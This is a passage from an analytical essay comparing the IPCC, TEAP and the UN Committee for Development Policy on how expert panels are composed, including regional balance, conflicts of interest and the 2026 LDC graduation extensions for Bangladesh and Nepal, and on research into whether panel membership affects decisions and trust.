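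Tandon's two counts differ by eight percentage points, or a little over 50 people. This is a net figure, because people move in both directions. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of the 13 are Saudi citizens.

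The IPCC's 51.4 per cent differs from Tandon's 50 per cent at least partly because the IPCC and Tandon classify countries differently. Tandon defines the global north as Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, so a Ukrainian author working in Kyiv is northern in both of Tandon's counts. The IPCC classes Ukraine as an economy in transition and therefore includes the same author in its 51.4 per cent. The difference of about nine points between 51.4 and 42 per cent is thus not the share of authors who are southerners working in the north.

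How authors are counted probably matters most for Africa. The IPCC counts 15.7 per cent of its authors, or about 104 people, as African, while Tandon finds around 70 at African institutions. Working Group I describes its authors as holding 62 citizenships, which suggests that the IPCC's regional figures are based on citizenship. If so, roughly a third of the African authors work outside Africa.

IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief that southern researchers often have a simpler route into the IPCC if they work for a northern employer, Tandon notes. The IPCC can therefore balance its authors evenly by citizenship while a larger share of the salaries, computers and library subscriptions behind its reports stays in the north. Counting authors by workplace would correct for that, but a Kenyan scientist in London would no longer count as southern, even though she may know Kenya's farms and ministries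 better than anyone else on her chapter team. The IPCC has not settled the question. In September 2025 it held an expert meeting on diversity, whose draft recommendations encourage the bureau to consider whether selecting authors by citizenship or by residence would better serve its goals.

### Changes since 1990

The share of authors who work in the global south has risen from 11 per cent in the first assessment, in 1990, to 38 per cent in the sixth, which ended in 2023, and 42 per cent now. Over the same period the US share fell from almost 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. The first assessment had only about 100 authors, of whom about a dozen worked in the global south.

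The countries with the most authors are still mostly rich. The United Kingdom has 59, the United States 55, Australia 34, Germany 32 and China 29. British and American institutions together have 114, well above Africa's total.

The US figure is down from 74 in the previous assessment, and might have fallen further. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from an IPCC meeting in China and ordered federal scientists to stop work on the assessment, according to a press report that Tandon cites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors last time and now has one, who is listed as retiring in April 2025. Nominations from observer organisations may explain why researchers at US institutions still hold so many places.

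It is less clear who holds the senior posts. Coordinating lead authors have the most influence over a chapter's structure, but the working groups publish one regional total that combines them with lead authors and review editors. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, a 2021 study of earlier assessments, found that author teams had become more diverse, but their senior members only partly so. Tandon's 2023 analysis found that in most reports since 2007, women held a smaller share of the coordinating lead author posts than of the lead author posts. As with TEAP, a government that looks only at the overall percentage could miss this gap.

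### Inside the author teams

Even a lead author may have little say in what her chapter concludes. Most of the evidence about this consists of personal accounts from the sixth assessment. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, who began working with the IPCC in 2019, was stunned by the treatment of researchers from the global south. In *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, Caretta and Maharaj (2024) based their argument on their own experience as authors.

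*Adverse Climate*, a longer essay by 21 authors including Maharaj, collects first-hand accounts, particularly from Working Group II. They describe barriers for authors from the global south, non-native English speakers, younger scientists and people outside universities. According to the essay, teams sidelined southern authors' contributions even in discussions of supposedly objective science.

People with a grievance are more likely to write such essays, and two of these accounts share an author. But one IPCC co-chair described a similar problem, telling Tandon in 2023 that "strong, dominant, often male voices tend to take over". *Survey of gender bias in the IPCC*, published in *Nature* in 2022, concluded that the IPCC needed to do more to include women's expertise, even though the number of women had improved. Together these sources make it likely that the problem is real, but they cannot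 establish how common it is or whether any finding would have been different without it.

A draft recommendation from the September 2025 meeting, which had 114 participants, may lead to better evidence. It would have staff monitor how long each person speaks at meetings and report the figures if necessary. Another would let people submit questions anonymously online, to help those who are uncomfortable speaking up. Participants did not agree on everything, and governments have not adopted the recommendations as rules.

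Language also affects what the authors read. Under Appendix A, they are to work mainly from peer-reviewed and internationally available literature. This protects credibility, but if a region's researchers publish little, or publish in local journals, the report covers that region largely through other people's studies. The choice of literature can also become political, as in the dispute over whether the emission scenarios that the IPCC assesses are fair to poorer countries. The draft recommendations propose guidance on finding sources in other languages. Some authors can't easily read English-language journals because their universities don't subscribe to them. For a special report on cities, Working Group II arranged for authors in developing countries to use journals through Utrecht University.

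The IIED (2026), a research institute, raises a related problem with knowledge that communities pass on by word of mouth. It reports that almost no lead authors are Indigenous, which leaves decisions about content and framing to others. Working Group II says it chose Indigenous knowledge holders for roles across its report. Both statements can be true if few of them were lead authors.

The IPCC (2025) told governments in a letter that writing a chapter typically takes several months of work on top of the meetings. It asked governments and observer organisations to pay their authors' travel costs if they could. The IPCC's trust fund helps authors from developing countries and economies in transition, but the IPCC warned that the fund might cover only a limited number of people and that the support might not last.

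Funding also affects selection. Governments approved funding for 130 trips for Working Group II, which chose 139 people from countries eligible for that support. Some of those countries can pay for their own authors, but the bureau acknowledged that it had considered funding limits when weighing regional balance.

Poorer countries seem to lack paid time for IPCC work more than they lack interested scientists. When Working Group II advertised six posts for early-career scientists from developing countries to assist the cities report's authors, more than 1,320 people applied. Unlike authorship, these posts came with funding.

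### Line-by-line approval

Even if scientists from M's region have little influence in the author teams, M's government can still affect the result by commenting on drafts. The IPCC sends every draft out for review, first to experts and then to governments and experts together, normally for eight weeks each time. Unlike TEAP, which keeps its drafts confidential, the IPCC afterwards publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so M can check how the authors answered its objections.

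Government delegates then meet to discuss and approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version written for politicians, line by line. The full chapters go through a lighter procedure called acceptance. Governments don't debate each line, but agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover must state that the working group has accepted the report but not approved it in detail.

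Government approval gives the summary legitimacy that does not depend on who wrote it. A government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists, even if none of its own citizens worked on the chapter.

Governments don't have equal capacity to use this right. The IPCC has 195 member governments, and 103 heads of delegation attended its session in Lima in October 2025. There were 115 participants from Europe and 39 from Africa. More governments may attend when there is a summary to approve, which there was not in Lima. Still, a delegation of one cannot follow several negotiations at once, and a small ministry may agree to wording it has not had time to study.

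The authors also lose some independence when governments approve the summary. Appendix A requires the summary to be consistent with the chapters, and says that coordinating lead authors should be consulted to ensure this. This protects reasonably well against sentences that contradict the science, but less well against omissions, because a summary can agree with every chapter and still leave out an inconvenient finding. Even after governments have accepted a report, its authors may have to change the chapters to match the approved summary, though they must list those changes in writing.

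For an assessment, letting governments help word the summary seems worthwhile, even though diplomats may weaken it. Governments have less reason to reject a text they helped to write, and anyone who suspects that the summary has been weakened can read the full chapters. The same procedure would work badly for a determination. If M had to agree to the sentence that placed it in a stricter tier, the panel's finding would become a recommendation that M could block.

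### The dispute over the timetable

Governments also set the IPCC's budget and decide when its reports come out, and in the current cycle these decisions have caused more trouble than the choice of authors. The Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress on climate change, ends at a summit in late 2028. Governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should appear before then. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed to settle this for the sixth meeting in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026. They also failed to agree on a budget.

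*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

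Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the summit. But the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would arrive by then.

Developing countries are divided over the timeline. Small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviews and allow wider participation. Bomzan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, adds that the faster schedule would leave authors less than three years and politicise the science by tying it to the stocktake.

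The point about participation is fair, because the authors do a lot of unpaid work and small ministries can spare few people for reviews. But the least developed countries, which presumably have the fewest people to spare, want the faster schedule. Some of the countries asking for delay also export a great deal of oil and gas, and have reason to prefer a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. This split also limits what M can learn from the percentage of authors from "developing countries". An author from Saudi Arabia and one from a Pacific island count the same towards the 51.4 per cent, although their governments are on opposite sides of the split.

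Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the resumed online session agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026 and put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

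In April the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later publication have already secured it by withholding consent.

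## The UN Committee for Development Policy: experts who classify countries

The UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) sorts countries into classes, which TEAP and the IPCC don't do. Every three years its 24 members compare poor countries with a set of numerical thresholds and recommend which should join or leave the list of least developed countries. Countries on the list get benefits that other developing countries don't, such as exporting to Europe free of duties and quotas. Leaving the list, which the UN calls graduation, eventually ends those benefits. Of the three bodies, the committee is the closest to the panel that moved M up a tier, because a country can lose benefits by scoring better.

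The UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 member states, gave the UN Committee for Development Policy its present form in July 1998 through the resolution *Further measures for the restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1998). Because there is no underlying treaty, no state has ratified a promise to accept the committee's findings, and states can change the procedure by passing another resolution. The committee describes its role as advising the Council. Its findings matter mainly because other governments attach trade preferences and aid to the list.

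### Twenty-four seats and no quota

Under the 1998 resolution, the UN Secretary-General nominates the experts "after consultation with interested Governments", and the Council approves them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. They should cover economic development, social development and environmental protection, and reflect "an adequate geographical and gender balance", but the resolution sets no numerical target for that balance.

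The Council could have set a regional quota for the Committee, since the same resolution set quotas for two other bodies. One of them, a committee on energy and natural resources, also had 24 experts: six from Africa, five from Asia, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from eastern Europe and six from the Western group. It probably had a quota because governments nominated its experts, and states in each region would want guaranteed seats. An official who draws up the whole list can balance it without a quota.

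The table below counts the members for 2025 to 2027 by nationality, as listed in the United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members of Subsidiary Organs*. It treats Japan and South Korea as developed, and Russia and Serbia as economies in transition. The last column shows how 24 seats would be divided in proportion to the number of states in each regional group.

| Regional group | Least developed | Other developing | In transition | Developed | All members | Proportional share |
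|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Eastern European | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Western European and other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 24 | 24 |

Fifteen of the 24 members, or 63 per cent, come from developing countries, compared with 48 per cent for TEAP, which has a numerical goal. Including the two members from economies in transition raises the committee's share to 71 per cent, against 51.4 per cent for the IPCC on the same basis. A general aim can evidently produce a well-spread committee, at least when the person drawing up the list takes it seriously. The Secretary-General also has an easier job than TEAP's co-chairs, because development economists work in every region, which is not true of specialists in aircraft fire suppression.

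The countries on the committee's list are less well represented. Only four members come from them (Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Guinea-Bissau and Malawi). These members hold a sixth of the seats, while the list covers more than a fifth of UN member states.

A count by nationality can also mislead, as it did for the IPCC. The Secretary-General's note for an earlier term, *Appointment of 24 members of the Committee for Development Policy* (2015), gives each nominee's job as well as nationality. Six of the 24 worked at universities in the United States, but only one of them was American. The others were French, Japanese, Pakistani, Burundian and Colombian. The nominee from Burundi, one of the poorest countries on the list, taught in Massachusetts. Fourteen nominees were citizens of developing countries, and 11 of them also worked in one.

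### The first list of names, December 1998

The Council first had to approve a list on 16 December 1998, about two weeks before the members' terms were due to start. According to the Council's *Provisional summary record of the 50th meeting* (1999), states had negotiated at length to end the previous members' terms, and the US delegate was surprised that nearly two thirds of the people on the new list were former members. He asked what criteria the UN's staff had used and how they had consulted governments.

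An official from the UN's economic department answered that staff had looked at at least 60 people. Many had been discouraged by the heavy, unpaid workload and by the timetable, under which the committee would learn its topics in February, meet in May and report by July. Staff had also wanted continuity, because calculating the committee's new index of countries' vulnerability was highly technical work. His recorded answer doesn't mention any consultation with governments.

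About a quarter of the nominees were women. The official said staff had found it impossible to recruit more women with the right technical qualifications while keeping the geographical balance. The Council's president, from Chile, called this a pity in a newly established body. Bangladesh's delegate proposed approving the list for two years instead of three so that the imbalance would not last as long. Mozambique's delegate pointed out that nothing guaranteed a better list in two years. The Council nevertheless approved all 24 nominees for two years. It asked the Secretary-General to pay attention to change, rejuvenation and gender balance in future, as long as the candidates were qualified.

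Rejecting the list would have left the committee without members in January, and the Council did not try to remove individual names. Shortening the term was a mild penalty, but it let the committee keep all its expertise and brought the next list forward by a year.

The shortage of women eased after 1998, perhaps because of the complaint. Half of the nominees in 2015 were women, as are 11 of the current 24 members, so the earlier shortage probably had more to do with where the staff had looked than with a lack of qualified women. Turnover did not improve. Seventeen of the 24 nominees in 2015 (71 per cent) were sitting members up for reappointment, a larger share than the one that had surprised the US delegate. One of the seventeen, José Antonio Ocampo of Colombia, now chairs the committee.

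In 1998, delegates complained that the committee had too many returning members and too few women. Nobody on record objected to the regional spread or suggested that the choice of experts would bias any country's classification.

### From a score to a decision

The committee sets the criteria as well as applying them, according to a UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) summary of its work. This gives it more freedom than the methyl bromide committee, which has to submit its standard assumptions to the parties every year. There are three criteria:

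- gross national income per person;
- a human assets index, which measures health and education;
- an economic and environmental vulnerability index, on which a lower score is better.

A country must score at least 66 on the human assets index and no more than 32 on the vulnerability index. The income threshold changes over time. It was $1,306 at the 2024 review, according to IANS's *Nepal requests UN to postpone LDC graduation until 2030 citing economic risks* (2026).

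A country can qualify by meeting two of the three criteria, as Clickmandu's *Nepal seeks UN delay in LDC graduation amid economic fears* notes. It can also qualify on income alone if it reaches twice the ordinary threshold, according to the Global Policy Forum's *LDCs and Their Graduation* (2022). Either way, it must qualify at two successive three-yearly reviews, which gives some protection against an unusual year and against national statistics that arrive late and are then revised.

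A country that qualifies twice does not graduate automatically. The committee also considers a profile of the country's vulnerabilities by the UN's trade and development body, an assessment of what the country would lose by graduating, and statements by its government. The committee does not need the government's consent, but it takes the government's concerns into account. In 2018 Nepal met two of the three criteria but stayed on the list because it preferred to wait after the earthquakes of 2015.

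The committee's recommendation then goes to the Council and the General Assembly, which sets the graduation date. In 2021 the committee recommended Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal for graduation. The Council endorsed this on 8 June, according to the United Nations' *ECOSOC adopts resolution on the 2021 CDP report* (2021). The three countries would normally have left the list in 2024, but the committee found that they needed more time because of the pandemic. The General Assembly agreed to five years of preparation "on an exceptional basis" and noted that the committee would check in 2024 whether five years was enough.

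Formally, the committee only recommends, but its finding comes closer to a determination once the Assembly has set a date for a country to leave the list. Until then, a country that objects gains from every delay because it keeps its benefits. After the date is set, the country leaves on that day unless the Assembly passes another resolution, much as strawberry growers had to stop fumigating in 2005 unless the parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted them.

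The UN Committee for Development Policy (2021) also proposed a way for countries to ask for more time, a "crisis response process" for emergencies that strike between its annual checks on graduating countries. The committee would analyse the crisis with the country and suggest responses under the Council's guidance. In 2023, the Assembly gave the Solomon Islands three more years, after the committee found that shocks had severely disrupted the country's preparations (United Nations, *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category*).

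### Bangladesh asks for three more years

Bangladesh joined the list in 1975 and was due to leave it on 24 November 2026. LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy, reports the country's scores and says the committee believes Bangladesh meets all three criteria "by wide margins".

| Criterion | Needed to graduate | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,346 or more | $2,921 |
| Human assets index | 66 or more | 79.4 |
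| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 32 or less | 23.7 |

Bangladesh's income is more than twice the threshold, so it would qualify even with failing scores on both indices if the income-only rule still applies. Its government did not dispute the figures. In November 2025, the interim administration told the committee that the country still met all three criteria and was on track to graduate a year later, according to the Dhaka Courier. In its monitoring report, the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) found "decent margins" on every criterion but warned that political upheaval had affected the momentum for graduation.

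Bangladesh's new government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day to delay the country's LDC graduation by three years. *UN panel sets up process to assess Bangladesh's request to delay LDC graduation* (Mirdha, 2026) lists the reasons given in the government's letter. The external reasons included the after-effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and instability in the Middle East, and the domestic ones included irregularities in the financial sector and the uprising of July 2024. Exporters feared losing 14 per cent of their sales, or about $8 billion a year. About 73 per cent of the country's goods exports benefit from the preferences that come with LDC status, according to *Three-year LDC extension could give Bangladesh vital time for export reform* (Times of Bangladesh, 2026).

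Since Bangladesh could not argue that it fell short of the criteria, it had to argue that it was in a crisis. According to Mirdha, the committee had to consider whether unanticipated and uncontrollable factors had caused the crisis. That takes much more judgment than checking whether a score of 79.4 is above a threshold of 66. A war abroad is easy to describe as unanticipated and uncontrollable, but weak bank supervision is not, because a government can do something about it.

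The government also used political channels. On 6 April the prime minister wrote to the Secretary-General asking for his personal support for the extension. A UN official, Rabab Fatima, replied that she was following up with the committee "in line with his guidance", according to The Financial Express' *Proposal forwarded to UN body for consideration* (2026). This may mean only that she passed on the letter, and nothing indicates that the Secretary-General pressed the committee for an answer. But he also nominates the committee's members, many of whom have served more than one term, so even a routine follow-up comes from an office with some influence over their reappointment.

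The committee published its crisis assessment at the start of June. According to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*, the committee concluded that an extension would be appropriate if Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms in the meantime. It disagreed with the government about how long the extension should be. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes the assessment as finding that "a shorter extension" would be "more conducive for a sustainable graduation".

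The committee acknowledged two points in favour of a three-year extension. All five earlier extensions for graduating countries had been that long, and uncertainty about shocks from abroad was unusually high. It weighed these points against the risk that a country well above the thresholds would depend on trade preferences for longer, and so take longer to move into more productive industries.

Two conflicting accounts of the finding soon appeared in Dhaka, and the committee's own words offered some support for each. A government press release on 2 June, which the state news agency, BSS, reported in *UN committee backs Bangladesh’s request for extension of LDC graduation period* (2026), described the committee as positive about an extension until November 2029. Two days later The Financial Express reported that the committee did not support a three-year deferral.

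On 21 July the Council took note of the committee's conclusions and recommended that the Assembly "take action on this matter" before 24 November. The UN's summary of that decision does not give a length for any extension. On 29 October Uruguay introduced a resolution on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, that gave Bangladesh the full three years. The Assembly adopted it by voice vote, and no country spoke against it, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). France, Canada and Ireland (speaking for the European Union) supported the extension and urged Bangladesh to get on with its reforms. According to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026), the resolution recognised economic uncertainties, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities.

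Bangladesh will now have had eight years to prepare instead of the original three.

### The same answer for Nepal

The same resolution also gave Nepal three more years. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) reports that Nepal had cited conflict in West Asia, disrupted supply chains, growth of only 2.3 per cent and slow progress with its transition strategy. According to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*, the committee again found an extension appropriate on a condition, this time a clear and time-bound plan to adjust that strategy.

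Nepal had a stronger case than Bangladesh. Its statistics office put income per person at $1,535, not far above the threshold, while Bangladesh's was more than double it. A Nepali official told The Kathmandu Post that the government thought it needed at least two to two and a half years, but it asked for a three-year delay (*Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints*, 2026).

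The two countries were in different positions but got the same three-year extension, as had all five before them. That length seems to be a convention, and the committee's preference for a shorter extension did not change it. The resolution did not cover Laos, which had been due to leave the list on the same day.

### How far the committee's authority reached

States accepted all of the committee's measurements. Bangladesh reported the same result itself, and the Assembly postponed the country's graduation without questioning that it qualified. States also followed the committee's advice to grant an extension and departed from it only on the length.

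Arguably, states hardly departed from the committee's advice there either. The committee had itself pointed out that three years matched past practice, and "would appear more conducive" is mild disagreement. The sentence that The Financial Express quotes also contains no number. States in the methyl bromide dispute could settle on the experts' figure, whereas the figure before the Assembly was Bangladesh's. If the committee had recommended eighteen months, delegates who wanted three years would at least have had to explain why.

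Even so, a firmer recommendation might have failed, because almost no one present had a reason to defend it. Keeping Bangladesh on the list costs importing countries some tariff revenue and its competitors some sales, but these losses are small and spread over many states, while Bangladesh had a large part of its export trade at stake. The European Union, whose market matters most in this case, spoke in favour of keeping it on the list. The case is therefore a limited guide to automatic reclassification under an AI treaty, where a state's rivals might object loudly to leniency.

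The committee's condition may be the weakest part of its finding, because a government that postponed its reforms would run little risk of losing the extra time. The committee continues to monitor both countries and can report that reforms have stalled. But the Assembly has set the November 2029 date by resolution, so an earlier date would presumably require another resolution.

The committee's membership had little to do with this. A body with a Colombian chair and 15 of its 24 members from developing countries is hard to dismiss as Western, and Bangladesh's government showed no sign of wanting to. It welcomed the finding and passed over the part it disliked. In 2004 the United States rejected figures from a committee with eight American members. The two disputes differ in most respects, but in both a government with a lot of trade at stake pressed for more than the experts had recommended,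 and the panel's composition did little to restrain it.

The UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) has begun to review the whole framework for graduation, including the idea behind the category, and has drafted changes to the procedures. Its 2026 report covers a review of the criteria ahead of the next round in 2027, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Clearer rules on when a country may have extra time, and how much, would leave less to convention.

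### A member from the country under review

Debapriya Bhattacharya, one of the committee's 24 members, is a Bangladeshi economist at a think tank in Dhaka. According to Mirdha, he attended the February 2026 meeting in New York where the committee took up Bangladesh's request. He also belongs to the team that monitors graduating countries. The Daily Star's *Smooth LDC Graduation* calls him the chief of that monitoring mechanism and reports that he explained the finding to journalists at his think tank's office.

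The 1998 resolution on the committee requires the experts to be independent but has no rules like TEAP's on disclosure and recusal. It is unclear from the newspaper accounts whether Bhattacharya helped to decide the finding on Bangladesh or stood aside.

If he took part, there is no sign that he swayed the result in his government's favour, since it got a less generous finding than it had asked for. In public he pressed the government to commit itself to reforms and to send the UN a plan for carrying them out. He also knows the country's ministries, banks and exporters better than a colleague from Sweden or Trinidad could. Still, a Bangladeshi helped to run the mechanism that assessed Bangladesh, and a garment exporter in a competing country would be entitled to ask what part he had played. With a published rule, that exporter would have an answer.

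The committee could let such members present evidence and answer questions, as recused members of TEAP may, and leave the conclusion to the others. But a rule based on nationality would never apply to the French and Japanese members, whose countries will never come up for graduation. It could apply only to the four members from countries on the list, who are the most likely to know what graduation does to a country like theirs.

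## The three bodies side by side, and what studies find about membership and trust

The CDP has a larger share of members from developing countries than TEAP or the IPCC, although it has no numerical rule on balance.

| | TEAP | IPCC | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments | Governments and observer organisations | The UN Secretary-General, after consulting interested governments |
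| Who appoints | The Meeting of the Parties; co-chairs choose ordinary committee members | The bureau of each working group | The Economic and Social Council |
| Rule on balance | Goal of about 50% from Article 5 parties | General aim, plus at least one author from a developing country per chapter | General aim with no number |
| Share from developing countries | 48% | 51.4%, including economies in transition; 42% work in the global south | 63%, or 71% including economies in transition |
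| Conflicts of interest | Yearly public disclosure; recusal by a three-quarters vote | Disclosure before appointment | A duty of independence, but no rules on disclosure or recusal in the 1998 resolution |
| Who can overrule the experts | The Meeting of the Parties | Governments, over the wording of the summary | The Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly |
| What depends on the finding | Exemptions from bans on chemicals | No state's duties, though negotiators use the reports | Trade preferences and aid |

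States have the most to lose from CDP findings, which can lead to a country losing duty-free access to its main export market. But TEAP has stricter rules, with a detailed procedure for recusal, probably because it needs members from chemical companies.

In all three bodies, governments propose candidates, or the UN at least consults them, and they can later reject or reword the result. It is hard to tell from these cases how much the identity of the experts matters, because a government that dislikes a finding has other ways to fight it. To isolate the effect of membership, researchers need either many similar decisions by one body or an experiment that changes only the panel.

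### Whether a seat changes the decision

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. It let industrialised countries buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. An Executive Board of ten members and ten alternates decided which projects could earn credits and approved the methods for calculating their emission cuts. A wind farm that cost €100 million to build could earn credits worth €6 million a year, so the Board's decisions mattered to investors and their governments.

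According to Carbon Market Watch's *The CDM Executive Board 2011* (2011), board members sat in a personal capacity, and a code of conduct followed in 2009 after serious concerns that members would promote projects in their home countries.

Those concerns had some basis. Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2009), in *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects*, analysed about 250 methods and nearly 1,000 projects that the board had considered by October 2007. A method was 22.6 percentage points more likely to be approved if a country hosting the project had someone on the board, after allowing for the first opinion of the board's technical panel. They found no such advantage before a country joined the board or after it left, so the effect probably doesn't come from some countries being better at writing proposals.

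For individual projects, the seat that helped was one held by the country buying the credits. It raised the chance of registration by 5.4 percentage points, but by less than one point once Flues and colleagues allowed for factors such as the countries' emissions and foreign investment. The effect could not have been much larger, because the board rejected only 5.8 per cent of projects.

The 22.6-point estimate is less certain than it looks because host countries and buyer countries tended to have seats at the same time. When the analysis included both, neither had a statistically significant effect on the approval of methods. Methods from international organisations, mainly the World Bank, had a 32.8-point advantage even though no organisation had a seat, so a seat was not the only route to influence.

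Most board members came from national bureaucracies, so the technical panel that advised them is a better comparison with TEAP. The panel's first opinions on methods were not significantly linked to political factors, such as who held seats on the board, but its final opinions were. The board then followed the final opinion in 215 of 218 cases. Lobbying seems to have influenced the experts between the two opinions, perhaps because a board member chaired their panel. Comparing only the final opinions with the board's decisions would have suggested that the experts were in charge. A government can spot such a change only if it sees the earlier version, which the IPCC would publish but TEAP would not.

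The rule that members serve in a personal capacity evidently did not keep national interests out. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) found a similar gap between rules and practice across 53 international organisations. Under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, the director-general proposes the main policies, but in practice committees of government delegates do. Lall scored each organisation's independence from states on a six-point index, once according to its formal rules and once according to how it worked, using criteria such as whether staff set the governing body's agenda. Each extra point of independence in practice went with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for independence on paper, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

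The performance ratings came from five Western donor governments, though they agreed moderately well with surveys that included stakeholders in developing countries. States may also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall tested for this and still found the link, but he had only 53 organisations, so the result should be treated with caution. He also measured the independence of whole organisations, not the nationality of their experts. His study gives reason to doubt that a clause on personal capacity is enough, but it does not show whether a panel with more members from M's region would reach a different answer.

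Analysts may also favour familiar countries without pressure from any government. Credit rating agencies sort states into classes by how likely they are to repay their debts, which is one of the closer parallels to sorting states into tiers. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) compared the ratings that nine agencies from six countries gave to 143 states. The agencies rated their home countries higher than economic and political conditions justified, by about one notch on average. They also favoured countries with a similar language or culture, and countries where banks from the agency's home country had more money at risk.

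The effect of language matters most for M, because it could arise among honest analysts who find unfamiliar countries riskier. But the agencies are companies with commercial interests, and each uses its own staff to rate countries. A mixed panel whose members had to defend their judgements to each other might do better.

Researchers can also look for bias by giving analysts the same data and checking whether the analysts' politics predict their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams estimated whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. In an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they reported that teams of pro-immigration researchers found more positive effects, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Teams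 with strong views either way also used methods that their peers rated lower.

This result has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found a coding error. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. But the estimates still vary widely. The teams ran 1,253 models on the same data, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. That range shows how much a finding can depend on who chooses the method, even if politics explains none of the variation.

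### How developing countries received global assessments

Much of the research on how governments receive expert findings consists of case studies of environmental assessments. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a collection of studies on why some assessments changed what governments did and others did not. The researchers drew their explanations from the cases instead of testing fixed hypotheses. This method is useful for finding possible explanations but poor at measuring how much each one matters.

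The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large international review published in 1995, clearly failed. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy assessing the assessment*, report that some countries, particularly developing ones, were hostile to it. One scientist who took part said that it "sank like a lead balloon". It did not shape the political agenda, and individual countries did not use it as a source for their conservation work. Resentment in developing countries may have contributed to its failure but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

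Frank Biermann, a political scientist, looked more directly at whether assessments were unfair to developing countries. In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, he found that many parts of the assessments favoured neither North nor South. Some parts, though, worked against the South's interests or overlooked them, because of the information they left out, the way they framed a problem or the methods they used. Biermann argued that even a few such cases fed a wider belief in the South that it could not take "international science" at face value. He saw more participation by experts from developing countries as the first step towards a remedy.

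A committee of the US National Academies, citing Biermann's later work, noted that global assessments matter less to decision makers in developing countries than to those in industrialised ones. This may be because too few authors come from developing countries, because the reports neglect the questions those countries care about, or because small ministries lack the staff to use them. These reasons are hard to separate because an assessment with few authors from developing countries is also more likely to neglect those countries' questions. The cases also concern assessments, so they show how governments neglect a report they distrust, whereas M would have to resist a determination openly.

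### What publics and elites respond to

An experiment can change a panel's members while keeping its report the same. Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, did this with 2,557 American adults in August 2019. Participants read about an imaginary influx of refugees at the US-Mexico border, which the UN refugee agency sent eight experts to investigate. Photographs showed a panel that was either all white or racially mixed, and either all male or mixed in gender. Half the participants read that the panel had found substantial evidence of mistreatment and was dissatisfied with the transfer of refugees. The other half read that it had found no mistreatment and was satisfied.

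The table compares the two effects in percentage points. The middle column shows how much agreement rose when the panel was mixed in race and gender instead of all white and all male. The last column shows how much agreement rose when the report was critical.

| Statement | Mixed panel | Critical report |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | +13.5 | +5.1 |
| The panel can be trusted | +11.8 | +8.6 |
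| The decision was right for refugees | +5.4 | +17.8 |
| The decision was right for Americans | +8.4 | +10.0 |

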